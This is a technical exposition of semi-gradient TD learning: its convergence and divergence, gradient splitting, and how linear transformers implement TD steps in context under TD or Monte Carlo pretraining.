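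Neural networks have no fixed set of features to project onto, but the gap between the current frozen-target loss and its minimum is still defined. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, study this gap in two-layer networks so wide that a probability distribution over neurons describes them. They add noise and a penalty on large weights to the mean TD update. The gap shrinks exponentially and the network converges to a single limit if the rate at which the network would settle with a fixed target is larger than the rate at which the loss responds to changes in the target.

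The noise and penalty that stabilise the process also bias the result. If a network of this kind can represent the true values, the root-mean-square error at the limit is at most √(τD/(1 − γ)). Here τ is the noise level, and D measures how far that network's weights are from the distribution that the noise and penalty alone would produce.

For linear estimates, TD can raise the MSPBE, and therefore this gap, even with tiny steps. But the distance to the fixed point always falls if the steps are small and the data follow the chain's long-run frequencies.

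### Gradient splitting

Liu and Olshevsky explain why with a quadratic whose gradient TD follows only in part. Let e = w − w* be the gap between the current weights and the TD fixed point w*, so that g(w) = −Ae. The quadratic is

Q(w) = (1 − γ) × average of (e·φ(s))² + γ × ½ × average of (e·φ(s′) − e·φ(s))².

The first average is over states and the second is over transitions. The expression has the same form as Ollivier's loss for reversible chains, except that it measures errors from the fixed point's estimates instead of the true values.

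To connect Q to TD, multiply out the second square. In the long run s′ has the same distribution as s, so half the average of the squared difference equals the average of (e·φ(s))² minus the average of (e·φ(s))(e·φ(s′)). Substituting this gives

Q(w) = average of (e·φ(s))² − γ × average of (e·φ(s))(e·φ(s′)) = eᵀAe.

Half the negative gradient of Q is −½(A + Aᵀ)e, and the TD step is −Ae. They differ whenever A is asymmetric. The vector −e points from the current weights to the fixed point, and its inner product with the TD step is eᵀAe. Its inner product with half the negative gradient is ½eᵀAe + ½eᵀAᵀe, which also equals eᵀAe because eᵀAᵀe is the transpose of the scalar eᵀAe. Both inner products are therefore Q(w), which completes the proof.

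Liu and Olshevsky call the TD direction a splitting of the gradient. In the gradient's matrix, entries (i, j) and (j, i) are equal. A splitting keeps their sum but can divide it between them in any way, so many rules split the same gradient. For example, TD on the reversed ring uses Aᵀ in place of A. If its fixed point is the same, it has the same Q, but it carries errors around the ring in the opposite direction. The average of the two updates is gradient descent on Q.

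The equality turns into a guarantee about distance. After one mean update with step size α,

new squared distance = old squared distance − 2αQ(w) + α²|g(w)|².

If no feature is redundant, Q is positive everywhere except at the fixed point, so a small enough step always brings the weights closer to it. Earlier proofs had only an inequality at this point in the argument, which kept the first part of Q and dropped the second.

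This argument does not show that Q itself falls. Q can rise, for example, on the ring with no rewards and two weights, where the three states have features (1, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0). The fixed point is w = (0, 0). At w = (1.09, 0.01) the estimates are 1.09, 0.1 and 0, and a mean update with α = 0.003 takes the weights to (1.089, 0.009). The squared distance to the fixed point falls from 1.1882 to 1.1860, as it must, but Q rises from 0.3667 to 0.3686. The MSPBE also rises from 0.337 to 0.341, and the Bellman error rises from 0.657 to 0.662. A smaller step would make these increases smaller but would not remove them.

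State 2's estimate drops quickly, from 0.1 to 0.09, because its feature is large. This lowers state 1's target by 0.009. State 1's own estimate drops by only 0.001, so it is now closer to its true value but further from its target.

But Q cannot stay high for long. Each step reduces the squared distance by about 2αQ, and the distance cannot go below zero, so the average of Q over many steps has to be small. Because Q is convex, its value at the average of the weights visited is no larger than its average value over those weights. Liu and Olshevsky apply this argument to noisy updates along a single run of the chain, with a safeguard that keeps the weights bounded. After T steps of size 1/√T, the expected value of Q at the averaged weights is at most a constant divided by √T. TD therefore minimises Q through its averaged weights, although a single step may increase Q.

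The two parts of Q also show which errors shrink slowly. The first part has a factor of 1 − γ, so as γ approaches 1, the bound weakens for an error that all states share, but not for differences between states. Liu and Olshevsky use this to improve the algorithm by having TD learn the differences and calculating the overall level separately, as the average reward divided by 1 − γ. On the ring with rewards 1, 0 and 0, the average reward is ⅓, which gives a level of 3.33, exactly the average of the three true values.

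*Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) finds a similar splitting for an algorithm that measures performance by average reward instead of discounted reward.

### Where the match is exact

If the chain is reversible, A equals Aᵀ, so A has no antisymmetric part. The TD step is then half the negative gradient of Q, and a small step always lowers Q. This is the linear case of Ollivier's theorem, in which the theorem's loss differs from Q only by a constant.

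The theorem also covers γ = 1, where the usual argument for TD's convergence fails because the Bellman update no longer shrinks the distance between value estimates. Undiscounted rewards normally sum to infinity, so Ollivier subtracts the average reward at each step. With γ = 1, the loss only compares the values of neighbouring states, so TD learns the differences between values, and an error common to all states doesn't affect the loss.

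TD and the residual gradient can also be compared term by term using Ollivier's formulas. Let F be the average squared error of the estimates, and let G be half the average squared difference between the errors of successive states. The loss for TD is (1 − γ)F + γG. On a deterministic chain, the squared Bellman error is (1 − γ)²F + 2γG. With γ = 0.9, the weight on F is 0.1 for TD and 0.01 for the residual gradient. If all states have the same error, G is zero and only F remains, which is why TD removed such an error ten times as fast on the ring. This comparison holds even if the ring is not reversible, because an equal error at every state is the same in both directions.

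### When TD diverges

In all these results for linear TD, each state's weight is how often the chain visits it. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy constructed a small example in which other weightings fail, and Asadi and colleagues work through it. State 1 always leads to state 2. State 2 returns to itself with probability 1 − ε and otherwise ends the episode. All rewards are zero. A single parameter w gives the estimates w for state 1 and 2w for state 2, so w = 0 gives the exact values.

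An update at state 1 moves w towards 2γw, which is further from zero than w if γ is above ½. An update at state 2 moves 2w towards 2(1 − ε)γw, which is closer to zero. Whether TD converges depends on how the updates are divided between the two states. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, it converges if state 1 receives less than 42% of them.

On-policy data satisfy this easily, because the process spends 20 steps in state 2, on average, for each visit to state 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) gives the same reason for the safety of on-policy sampling in this example. (The triad in the title is bootstrapping, approximate values and off-policy data, which are dangerous in combination.)

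If the two states receive equal shares, the mean update is +0.11w, and w grows without limit from any nonzero start. TD is then descending −0.055w², which has no minimum and reaches its maximum at the correct weight, w = 0.

Freezing the target for longer does not help here, because solving each frozen-target problem exactly still multiplies w by 1.044. Even perfect minimisation diverges when each new loss is worse than the last. *Target Network and Truncation Overcome The Deadly Triad in Q-Learning* (2022) reports the same limitation for Q-learning, a relative of TD that learns the values of actions. A frozen target prevents divergence in Baird's example, where the features can represent any set of values, but the paper gives another example where it fails.

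Gradient-TD works here. It multiplies TD's update by AᵀC⁻¹, which is −0.11/2.5 = −0.044. The negative sign reverses the update, so w shrinks to zero, though far more slowly than it grew under TD.

Nonlinear estimates can diverge even when the data come from the policy being evaluated. In Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's three-state spiral example, the estimates always sum to zero, so they lie in a plane. With γ = 0.9, the three TD errors form a vector in that plane. Its inward component, towards the true values at the centre, is 0.775 times the size of the estimates. Its sideways component is 0.390 times their size and arises because the chain moves round the ring more in one direction than the other.

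If the estimates could move freely, they would follow the arrow and spiral into the centre, but the single parameter restricts them to a fixed curve. Suppose that curve is a spiral that winds outwards in the same direction as the sideways component. If it turns more than about twice as fast as it grows (0.775/0.390 is 1.99), a step outwards along the curve is closer to the arrow's direction than a step inwards. TD therefore moves the estimates outwards, and it continues to do so because the same is true at every later point.

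## A linear transformer whose layers carry out TD

Wang, Blaser and colleagues built a linear transformer in which each layer performs exactly one batch TD step. They trained such networks on tasks from chains whose mean TD update is not the gradient of any function, so the trained networks learn from their context without following the gradient of an ordinary loss.

### The prompt and the two matrices

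The prompt is a matrix with one column for each transition in the record. From top to bottom, each column contains the features φ of the state just left, the features φ′ of the next state multiplied by γ, and the reward. With d features, that makes 2d + 1 entries. One more column contains the features of the query state, whose value the network has to estimate, and zeros in the remaining entries.

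For the shop's record of one move from Day to Night and one move back, with Night as the query, the prompt is:

| | Day → Night | Night → Day | Query: Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current state's features | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Next state's features, times 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom row | 1 | 0 | 0 |

This format puts both states of a transition in one token, so the network doesn't have to pair them. It also includes the discount factor in the data, so the same weights work for any γ.

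Each layer has two weight matrices. Q merges the usual query and key matrices, and the attention score between columns zᵢ and zⱼ is zᵢᵀQzⱼ. P merges the matrices that determine what one column adds to another. With n transitions in the context, the layer makes the change

zⱼ ← zⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢᵀQzⱼ) Pzᵢ.

A fixed mask limits the sum to the n context columns, so the query column receives information from the transitions but does not affect them.

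In blocks of size d, d and 1, the weights for TD are

```
      0   0   0              −αI   αI   0
P  =  0   0   0        Q  =   0    0    0
      0   0   1               0    0    0
```

P picks out the bottom entry of a column, which we can call yᵢ, and writes only to the bottom row. The features therefore stay the same at every depth. Multiplying out Q gives the score

zᵢᵀQzⱼ = −α φᵢ·(φⱼ − γφⱼ′),

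so one layer changes the bottom row by

yⱼ ← yⱼ − (α/n) Σᵢ yᵢ φᵢ·(φⱼ − γφⱼ′).

The theorem also allows any d × d matrix in place of αI, which turns each step into preconditioned TD.

### Why each layer is a TD step

At every depth, the bottom row of the context columns holds the TD errors of the transitions under some implicit weights w. The bottom entry of the query column is the negative of the query state's value estimate, −w·φ(s). We can prove both by induction over the layers.

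They hold at the input with w = 0. All value estimates are then zero, so each transition's TD error equals its reward, and the query entry is 0.

Now suppose they hold after some number of layers, so that yᵢ = δᵢ. A batch TD step would add Δ = (α/n) Σ δᵢφᵢ to w. For transition j, this raises the target by γΔ·φⱼ′ and the current state's estimate by Δ·φⱼ. The TD error therefore falls by Δ·(φⱼ − γφⱼ′), which is

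(α/n) Σᵢ δᵢ φᵢ·(φⱼ − γφⱼ′).

The layer subtracts exactly this amount from yⱼ. After the layer, the bottom row thus holds the TD errors under w + Δ.

The same argument covers the query column, which has the form of a transition with zero reward into a state with zero value. The TD error of such a transition is −w·φ(s). The network reverses the sign of the final query entry to output the estimate w·φ(s), without the weights w appearing anywhere in the network.

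In the regression networks that von Oswald and colleagues studied, a layer subtracts the change in each prediction from a fixed label. A TD layer does the same subtraction, but the block αI in Q also adds the change in the next state's estimate, because the target has changed too. Wang and colleagues checked their algebra numerically on random prompts, and the transformer's output after 40 layers matched the result of 40 ordinary TD steps to about ten decimal places.

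### Two layers on the shop's record

With α = 1, each score is the effect that a TD step for one transition has on the TD error of another. The step for the move out of Day adds a multiple of (1, 0) to w, which raises both states' estimates equally. For the move out of Night, a rise of 1 in both estimates raises the target by 0.9 and the estimate by 1, so the score is −0.1. The step for the move out of Night adds a multiple of (1, 1), which raises Day's estimate by 1 and Night's by 2. The target for the move out of Day then rises by 1.8, but its estimate rises by only 1, so the score is +0.8. The full set of scores is:

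| | Effect on Day → Night | Effect on Night → Day | Effect on query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step for Day → Night | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| Step for Night → Day | 0.8 | −1.1 | −2 |

The bottom row starts as 1, 0, 0, with the 1 in the Day → Night column, so the first layer adds half of that transition's scores to the row (half because n = 2). In the second layer, both transitions contribute. For example, the query entry changes by ½ × (0.95 × (−1) + (−0.05) × (−2)) = −0.425.

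| | TD error, Day → Night | TD error, Night → Day | Query entry | Implicit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| After layer 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 | −0.5 | (0.5, 0) |
| After layer 2 | 0.8825 | −0.07 | −0.925 | (0.95, −0.025) |

Computing the TD errors directly from the implicit weights gives the same numbers. After layer 2, the estimates are 0.95 for Day and 0.925 for Night, so the TD error for leaving Day is 1 + 0.9 × 0.925 − 0.95 = 0.8825.

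The network's estimate for Night is 0.925, but the true value is 4.74. With this step size, the estimate takes 24 layers to come within 10% of it. A shallow network therefore returns an early TD iterate, well short of the TD fixed point. The MSPBE, which is zero at the fixed point, falls only from 0.5 to 0.39 after two layers.

### The same architecture can descend a loss

The residual gradient is a true gradient method for the squared TD error, and a linear transformer can run it on the same prompt. P stays the same, and Q gets two more blocks:

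```
      −αI    αI   0
Q  =   αI   −αI   0
        0     0   0
```

The score between two columns becomes −α(φᵢ − γφᵢ′)·(φⱼ − γφⱼ′), which is symmetric in i and j when both are context columns. TD's score has φᵢ on one side and φⱼ − γφⱼ′ on the other, so it usually changes when i and j are swapped. In the shop example, the two scores between the transitions are −0.1 and 0.8 for TD, and both are 0.89 for the residual gradient.

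On the three-state ring with one-hot features, TD's scores show the same one-way dependence that rules out a loss. With α = 1, the step for the move from 2 to 3 affects the TD error of the move from 1 to 2 with a score of 0.9, while the score in the opposite direction is 0.

The update to w can follow the gradient of a loss even when the scores are asymmetric. The shop's scores are asymmetric, but its matrix A is symmetric, so TD on this record descends a quadratic. The scores show which algorithm a layer runs, but whether TD follows a gradient on a given record depends on A. The residual gradient always follows one, and its loss is half the average squared entry of the bottom row over the context columns.

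That loss can fall in either network, so a drop does not show which algorithm is running. On the shop's record, the average squared TD error starts at 0.5. With the residual gradient's Q, it falls to 0.27 after one layer and stays near there after the second. With TD's Q, it falls to 0.45 and then 0.39, although TD does not follow the loss's gradient. The outputs are easier to tell apart. After two layers, the residual-gradient network estimates Night at −0.39, although no reward in the record is negative.

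With four features, Q has 81 entries. The Q that implements TD has 8 nonzero entries and the one that implements the residual gradient method has 16, so the architecture also allows a network to learn the gradient method.

### One layer cannot separate TD from regression

Because the forward pass starts from w = 0, the first TD step uses only rewards and the current states' features:

w = (α/n) Σ Rᵢφᵢ.

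Starting from w = 0, gradient descent on ½ × the average of (w·φᵢ − Rᵢ)², the loss for predicting the immediate reward, takes the same first step as TD. A one-layer network with TD's weights is therefore also the regression network of von Oswald and colleagues, with rewards as labels. Neither γ nor the next states affect its output, so no test of its outputs can distinguish the two descriptions.

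The block αI in the top middle of Q has no effect in this case because it multiplies the part of a column that holds the next state's features, and that part is zero in the query column. The block matters only for changes to the context columns, and a one-layer network never uses those changes. Wang and colleagues therefore list a second set of one-layer weights for TD, in which this block is zero. In their experiments, one-layer networks learned this version.

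The two sets of weights give different estimates from the second layer on. Without the block, the score is −αφᵢ·φⱼ and the bottom row holds Rⱼ − w·φⱼ, the error in predicting the immediate reward, so each layer takes a gradient step on reward regression. On the shop's record, both networks' estimate for Night is 0.5 after one layer. After two layers, the regression network's estimate is 0.25 and the TD network's is 0.925. With more layers, the regression estimate approaches 0, the reward for leaving Night, while the TD estimate approaches 4.74.

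Bootstrapping depends on this one block, and testing whether training has produced it requires a network with at least two layers. The residual gradient is easier to rule out because it already differs from TD in the first layer, where its estimate for Night is −0.4.

### Traces and average rewards

The same components can implement other TD algorithms. For TD(λ), which also adjusts the estimates of earlier states, Wang and colleagues keep P and Q and change only the mask. The new mask replaces φᵢ in the score with a trace, which is a weighted sum of φᵢ and the features of all earlier states in the record. A state's weight is multiplied by a constant for each step back in time. The paper writes this constant as λ, but it corresponds to γλ in the usual definition of TD(λ). Unlike the plain TD network, this one depends on the order of the columns.

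If the constant equals γ, the layer runs TD(1), which amounts to regression on observed returns, except that each return includes only the rewards in the rest of the record and uses the estimate for the record's last state in place of later rewards. Changing the mask while keeping the same trained weights therefore changes the algorithm from TD(0) to something close to a gradient method.

Average-reward TD handles tasks without discounting. It subtracts the average reward so far from each reward, then learns how much better or worse each state is than average. To implement this, the transformer needs a second attention head (a parallel copy of the attention operation) and an extra row in the prompt that starts at zero. One head subtracts the running average from the rewards, and the other processes the extra row, where the network accumulates the differences between successive states' estimates.

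Wang and colleagues left open whether training can produce these weights or those for the residual gradient. For TD(0) they ran the experiment.

### Training on random chains

The tasks are variations on Boyan's chain, a standard test problem for value estimation. Each task has ten states in a row. The process moves ahead one or two states from each of the first eight, always goes from state 9 to state 10, and jumps from state 10 to any of the ten. Each new task has new random transition probabilities. Its rewards and the four features of each state are also new, all drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Because there are only four features for ten states, the estimates usually cannot match the true values exactly.

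These chains are not reversible. The process often moves from state 1 to state 2, but it can return to state 1 only through state 10. Apart from staying at state 10, the only moves that a single step can undo are those between state 10 and states 8 and 9. With random features, the matrix A is therefore asymmetric with probability 1, so the mean TD update on each of these tasks is not the gradient of any loss. The same holds for almost every context of 30 transitions, since most of the transitions have no matching reverse. If a network runs TD on these tasks, we cannot explain it as gradient descent that happens to coincide with TD, though we could for the shop.

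The main experiment used three layers that share one P and one Q. With four features, P and Q are 9 × 9 matrices, so the network has 162 parameters. Wang and colleagues trained all of them from small random values on 4,000 tasks, with about 320 parameter updates per task. One run took about 20 minutes on an ordinary processor.

Each update compares two outputs of the network. For the first, the network receives 30 transitions and a query state from later in the same run of the chain. For the second, it receives the same window moved forward by one step, with the next state as the query. The training rule is also TD, applied to the parameters θ. It computes the TD error from the reward and the two outputs, without using any true values, and multiplies the error by the gradient of the earlier output.

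The learned matrices, averaged over 30 random seeds, closely match the construction. In P, the bottom-right entry grows while the others stay near zero. In Q, the diagonal of the top-left block sums to almost −4, the diagonal of the block next to it sums to almost 4, and the remaining entries stay near zero.

Before making this comparison, Wang and colleagues divided each matrix by its largest entry and reversed the signs of both matrices where necessary. These changes don't affect which algorithm the network implements, because reversing both signs leaves the output unchanged and the overall scale of P and Q only sets the step size. After rescaling, no entry can be larger than 1, so a sum of 4 means that all four diagonal entries are about equal. The network therefore learned plain TD with one step size for all features.

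The learned Q also rules out the two closest gradient methods, because reward regression would have no second block and the residual gradient would have two more blocks below. Wang and colleagues note that this fits the common experience that TD usually works better than the simple residual gradient. But they pretrained the model with a form of TD, so the experiment cannot separate the merits of TD from the influence of the training rule. A later paper by Wang, Chandra and Zhang examines why pretraining finds these weights.

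### Depth, shared weights and behaviour

Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with one, two and four layers. The networks with two or more layers learned the block responsible for bootstrapping, and deeper networks matched the construction more closely.

They also compared each trained network with batch TD, running one TD step per layer on the same context with a separately fitted step size. They measured the average squared difference between the two sets of value estimates, weighting each state by how often the chain visits it. They then fitted a linear function to the network's estimates and measured the angle between its weights and those of TD. Finally, they compared how the two outputs respond to small changes in the query's features. Networks of every depth came close to TD on all three measures, as did a three-layer network trained on larger tasks with 20 states, eight features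 and 60 transitions of context.

When Wang and colleagues let each layer have its own weights, as in an ordinary transformer, networks with two, three and four layers still gave nearly the same estimates as TD after a few hundred tasks. Their weights matched the construction less well. In a three-layer network, the first layer was close to it, but the block responsible for bootstrapping weakened in the later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the layers may take on slightly different roles.

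The block's absence from the last layer has a simpler explanation. Only that layer's change to the query column reaches the output, and the query column has zeros where the next state's features would be. The block therefore has no effect on the output, as in a one-layer network, and growing it would not reduce the training error. Its absence is compatible with an exact TD step. This explanation does not apply to the middle layer, because the last layer uses the TD errors that the middle layer leaves in the context columns. The block's fading in the middle layer is a departure from the construction, although it has little effect on the estimates.

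### Other tasks and other architectures

CartPole is a control problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Wang and colleagues turned it into a family of value-estimation tasks by varying the masses, the length of the pole, gravity, the force of each push and the time between steps. The policy pushed right with a fixed probability that differed between tasks, and a new attempt began whenever the pole fell or the cart went out of bounds. They gave the states random features and replaced the usual reward with random rewards, so the tasks keep CartPole's dynamics but not its goal.

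A three-layer network with shared weights again learned the construction, with some noise, using 250 transitions of context and 10,000 tasks. These dynamics are also irreversible, because a cart moving right will be further right at the next step and cannot return directly to the state it just left.

The evidence for softmax attention in the same paper is weaker, because it concerns only behaviour. A three-layer softmax network gave estimates close to those of linear TD, but its output responded differently to changes in the query's features. Some difference is expected, since TD's estimate is linear in those features and a softmax network's output generally is not. The responses were more similar on tasks where the true values were linear in the features. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) repeats the three-layer experiment with a modified softmax and examines the weights. At the best checkpoint,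 the weights give the reward and the discounted next estimate a positive sign and the current estimate a negative sign, as in the TD error.

Recurrent networks, the standard choice for sequences before transformers, process one token at a time and carry information forward in a hidden state. Without nonlinearities, such a network can only add up fixed linear functions of the tokens, so it cannot multiply a TD error by a feature, as a TD step requires. Wang and colleagues also trained a nonlinear recurrent network with three layers on Boyan's chain. Its error on the training tasks fell, but on new tasks its estimates got worse as the context grew, while the transformer's estimates improved. Each layer had only four hidden units, so this result may not apply to larger recurrent networks.

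All of these networks estimate values under a fixed policy and never choose an action. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that they did not test large environments such as Atari games. Their method also needs a generator of random tasks, which someone with only a fixed set of recorded data does not have.

The tasks must also vary enough for in-context TD to emerge. It did not emerge when every task had the same transition probabilities or the same features. A likely reason is that the parameters can store whatever stays the same across tasks. If the transition probabilities never change, for example, the true values are the same linear function of the rewards in every task. A network could then learn parts of that function during pretraining instead of learning how to compute values from its context.

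## Pretraining with and without a loss gives the same in-context TD

Wang, Blaser and colleagues pretrained their transformers with TD, so the TD steps in the forward pass could have been copied from the training rule. Wang, Chandra and Zhang tested this by pretraining the same kind of network once with TD and once with Monte Carlo returns. Only the Monte Carlo rule follows the gradient of a loss, but both rules produced the weights for in-context TD.

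What pretraining minimises when it changes the parameters θ is therefore a separate question from what the forward pass minimises when it changes the implicit weights w.

### Two training rules for one network

Under both rules, the network receives a context from a random task and a query state s, and outputs a value estimate V(s; θ). Multi-task TD, the rule from the earlier experiments, applies TD to the parameters:

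θ ← θ + α (R + γV(s′; θ) − V(s; θ)) ∇V(s; θ),

where ∇V lists the slopes of the output with respect to the parameters. Multi-task Monte Carlo uses the return G from s as the target:

θ ← θ + α (G − V(s; θ)) ∇V(s; θ).

The Monte Carlo rule is gradient descent on ½(G − V)². The average of this loss is half the mean squared value error plus half the variance of the returns. The parameters don't affect that variance, so the rule descends the value error, averaged over tasks. Wang, Blaser and colleagues note that multi-task TD is only a semi-gradient method.

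The tasks were Boyan's chains with five states, one-hot features, random rewards and random transition probabilities, with γ = 0.9. During training, the prompt had one column per state instead of one per observed transition. Each column held the exact probabilities of all possible next states, multiplied by γ, in place of a sampled next state. The network had 30 layers that shared one P and one Q, each an 11 × 11 matrix.

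Each run went through 20,000 tasks and made one parameter update per task, averaged over a batch of 64 query states. For the Monte Carlo version, Wang, Chandra and Zhang simulated another 200 steps from every query state to get its return. Cutting the return off there makes almost no difference, because 0.9²⁰⁰ is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. Because of the extra simulations, the Monte Carlo experiments took about 15 hours on a 150-core machine, while the TD experiments took about 50 minutes. Each experiment had 20 trials.

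After each trial, they tested the network on ten new tasks, with contexts of 5 to 100 sampled transitions. Under both training rules, the value error fell as the context grew, so the networks could estimate values from samples even though their training prompts contained exact probabilities.

The learned matrices also match the TD construction under both rules, apart from mild noise. The noise looks similar too, so Wang, Chandra and Zhang speculate that the two rules converge to the same weights. Their evidence is a visual comparison of matrices averaged over the 20 trials and scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Averaging can hide differences between trials, and scaling removes the step size, so the comparison is stronger evidence for a shared pattern than for identical weights. But noise that was independent between trials would largely cancel in the average, so the similar noise that remains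 suggests that both rules move the weights away from exact TD in the same direction.

The pattern also appeared with 5, 10 and 60 layers, and with 3 and 10 states. In another test, the training tasks came from a different family of chains, in which the states form a loop with random shortcuts. The networks still estimated values on Boyan's chains, and their estimates were again more accurate with longer contexts.

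Copying cannot explain the Monte Carlo result. That training rule never bootstraps, but the network it produces does.

### An invariant set for one layer

Wang, Blaser and colleagues had already tried to explain why pretraining finds these weights. They proved that the expected multi-task TD update for a one-layer network has an invariant set of parameters, meaning that the update never moves parameters out of the set. In this set, only the bottom-right entry of P can be nonzero. Q has a multiple of the identity matrix, cI, in its top-left block, another, c′I, in the block below it, and zeros elsewhere.

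The proof assumes that the features are independent of the rewards and transition probabilities. It also assumes that swapping two features, or reversing the sign of one, leaves the distribution of features unchanged. Independent draws between −1 and 1 satisfy both conditions.

The theorem then follows from symmetry. For parameters in the set, the output depends on the features only through inner products, so it stays the same if one feature changes sign in every state. An off-diagonal entry in one of Q's blocks multiplies two different features, so changing the sign of one of them changes the sign of the update to that entry. The original task and the sign-changed task are equally likely, so these updates cancel on average. Similarly, swapping features shows that all diagonal entries of a block receive the same expected update. Each block therefore remains a multiple of the identity.

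This argument would work equally well with the Monte Carlo error in place of the TD error. It helps explain why the learned blocks have one step size for all features, but not why they implement TD. The set includes one-layer TD (c′ = 0), the first step of the residual gradient (c′ = −c), and a network that always outputs zero. Wang, Blaser and colleagues also left open whether training ever brings the parameters into the set.

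### The expected update vanishes with depth

The theorem of Wang, Chandra and Zhang covers deep networks and concerns the norm of the expected update (NEU), which researchers first used for linear TD. In linear TD, the NEU is the squared length of the mean update g(w). *A new Gradient TD Algorithm with only One Step-size* (2023) traces it to a 2008 paper by Yao and Liu. *Proximal Gradient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) points out that the NEU and the MSPBE measure the same vector, except that the MSPBE weights it by C⁻¹. For linear TD, both are zero exactly where the mean update is zero.

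Wang, Chandra and Zhang apply the idea to the transformer's parameters. They average the multi-task TD update over tasks, query states and next states, and define NEU as the sum of the absolute values of the average's entries. They prove that, for a network whose layers share the in-context TD weights, NEU approaches zero as the number of layers L grows. Since NEU cannot be negative, they call these weights a global minimiser of the pretraining loss.

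The proof multiplies a quantity that shrinks exponentially by one that grows only polynomially. The first is the expected TD error of the network's output. Let r list the expected rewards and T hold the transition probabilities. With the training prompt and a step size of 1, each layer computes

w ← r + γTw.

Starting from zero, L layers therefore add up the expected discounted rewards of the next L steps. The TD target for a state adds its reward to the discounted L-step estimate of the next state, which gives an (L + 1)-step estimate. Subtracting the state's own L-step estimate leaves only the expected reward L steps ahead, multiplied by γᴸ, so the error is at most γᴸ times the largest reward.

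In the shop example, two layers give estimates of 1 for Day and 0.9 for Night. The target for Day is 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81, so the error is 0.81. The error is 0.9² times the reward of 1 that the shop earns two steps later, when it is back in Day.

The second quantity is the slope of the output with respect to the parameters. Because all layers share the same weights, a small change to Q affects every layer. The proof shows that this change's effect on a context column's bottom entry grows at most in proportion to the number of layers so far. The query column accumulates these effects over all L layers, so its slope grows at most like L². NEU is therefore at most a constant times L²γᴸ, plus a smaller term, and approaches zero as L grows. The proof of the Monte Carlo version is the same, except that the error is at most γᴸ times the largest value instead of the largest reward.

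The theorem gives little information about networks of the size used in the experiments. With γ = 0.9, the main factor in the bound, ½L(L + 1)γᴸ, increases until about 19 layers. It is 8.9 at 5 layers, 19.7 at 30 and 0.13 at 100. The bound is loose, so the actual NEU may be much smaller. But the TD pattern already appeared with five layers, where γᴸ is still 0.59, so the infinite-depth limit cannot fully explain it.

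### What "global minimiser" means here

Multi-task TD moves the parameters in the direction of the expected update. It does not descend NEU, which measures only the size of that update. NEU is therefore zero at every fixed point of pretraining, whether the network there is good or bad.

For example, suppose every entry of P and Q is zero. The network then outputs zero for every state. All the slopes are also zero, because entries of P affect the output only when multiplied by entries of Q, and vice versa. The expected update is therefore exactly zero at every depth under both training rules, so this useless network is also a global minimiser of NEU. It reaches the minimum at a finite depth, while the TD weights only approach it. Training from small random weights can move away from this point, but NEU does not measure that.

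The theorem excludes the all-zero network by restricting the parameters. It requires P to be zero outside its bottom row and sets the last entry of that row to 1. It also requires Q to be zero in its last row and column. For five states, this leaves 110 adjustable entries out of 242.

The restricted set contains minimisers other than the TD weights, and Wang, Chandra and Zhang claim only that the TD weights are a minimiser. The weights for the residual gradient also belong to the set. With one-hot features and exact transition probabilities, the Bellman error is zero only at the true values, so the residual gradient converges to them if its step size is small enough. Its expected TD error then shrinks exponentially with depth, while its slopes grow no faster than a polynomial. Its NEU therefore approaches zero, by the same reasoning as for TD. The same holds for in-context TD with a smaller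 step size.

NEU also does not show whether training near a resting point moves toward it or away from it. For a rule without a loss, that depends on how the expected update changes near the point, which the theorem does not cover. The evidence that pretraining reaches the TD weights comes from the experiments.

A stronger result holds for Monte Carlo pretraining. Wang, Chandra and Zhang separately prove that the output of a network with the TD weights approaches the true value as depth grows, so its value error, the loss that Monte Carlo pretraining descends, approaches zero. Requiring the value error to approach zero rules out the all-zero network, whose estimates are wrong, but not the residual gradient.

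TD and the residual gradient differ much more at a finite depth. On the one-way ring of three states with the same kind of prompt, each TD layer with a step size of 1 reduces the error by 10%, so 30 layers leave 4% of it. After 30 layers, the residual gradient with its best constant step size still leaves 80% of the error that all three states share. If Boyan's chains behave similarly, a 30-layer network has a much lower value error with TD than with the residual gradient. This may be why a training rule that never bootstraps produces a network that bootstraps, though Wang, Chandra and Zhang did not test this explanation.

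Later papers prove similar theorems for other architectures. Xie and colleagues consider a network that generates successive weight vectors as tokens, in the limit of many tokens. They measure the size of the update for each trajectory and average these sizes, so updates from different trajectories cannot cancel the way they can in NEU. But their trajectories all come from one Markov reward process, and their theorem also restricts the parameters to a sparse pattern. *Beyond Linear Attention* proves a global-minimiser theorem for softmax attention.

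### From the pretraining loss to the in-context rule

The Monte Carlo experiment is the clearest case because its pretraining loss is known. That loss depends on θ through the network's final output and is low when the output is close to the true value. This does not imply that each layer moves w down the gradient of the value error. Computing that gradient would require true values or simulated returns, which the prompt does not contain.

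The training prompt lists every state once, so A is I − γT, which is asymmetric because Boyan's chain has one-way moves. The in-context TD step is therefore not the gradient of any function of w on any of these tasks, even when the network was trained by gradient descent on a known loss.

The value error still falls at every layer, because each layer replaces the estimates with their TD targets, which cuts the error to at most γ² = 0.81 of its previous size. The same bound holds for the mean squared Bellman error, which was not used in pretraining, so the decline in value error does not show that the network minimises its pretraining loss as it runs.

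In *Provable Transformer Context Compression for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Mo and colleagues (2026) study how much a loss on the final output reveals about the steps before it. They fix P and train two blocks of Q to reproduce TD. If the loss depends only on the output after convergence, TD with any step size between 0 and 1 minimises it, because the step size does not change the fixed point. The weights for these step sizes differ only in scale, which Wang, Chandra and Zhang removed before comparing their matrices.

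Zhao and colleagues then trained on 2,400 tasks with 24 states each, using three different losses. With a version of the final-output loss at 30 steps, the normalised error in the parameters stayed at 0.51. On new tasks, the final outputs were within 0.04 of TD's, but the intermediate estimates were off by up to 0.63. When the loss compared the estimates with TD's after every step, the parameter error fell to 0.0033 after 20,000 updates. A third loss, which specified the correct result of a single update for a wide range of inputs, recovered the parameters almost perfectly. The two losses that identified the update rule had TD's individual steps in their targets, so in those cases the researchers had chosen the in-context rule before training.

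## TD through chain of thought and through softmax attention

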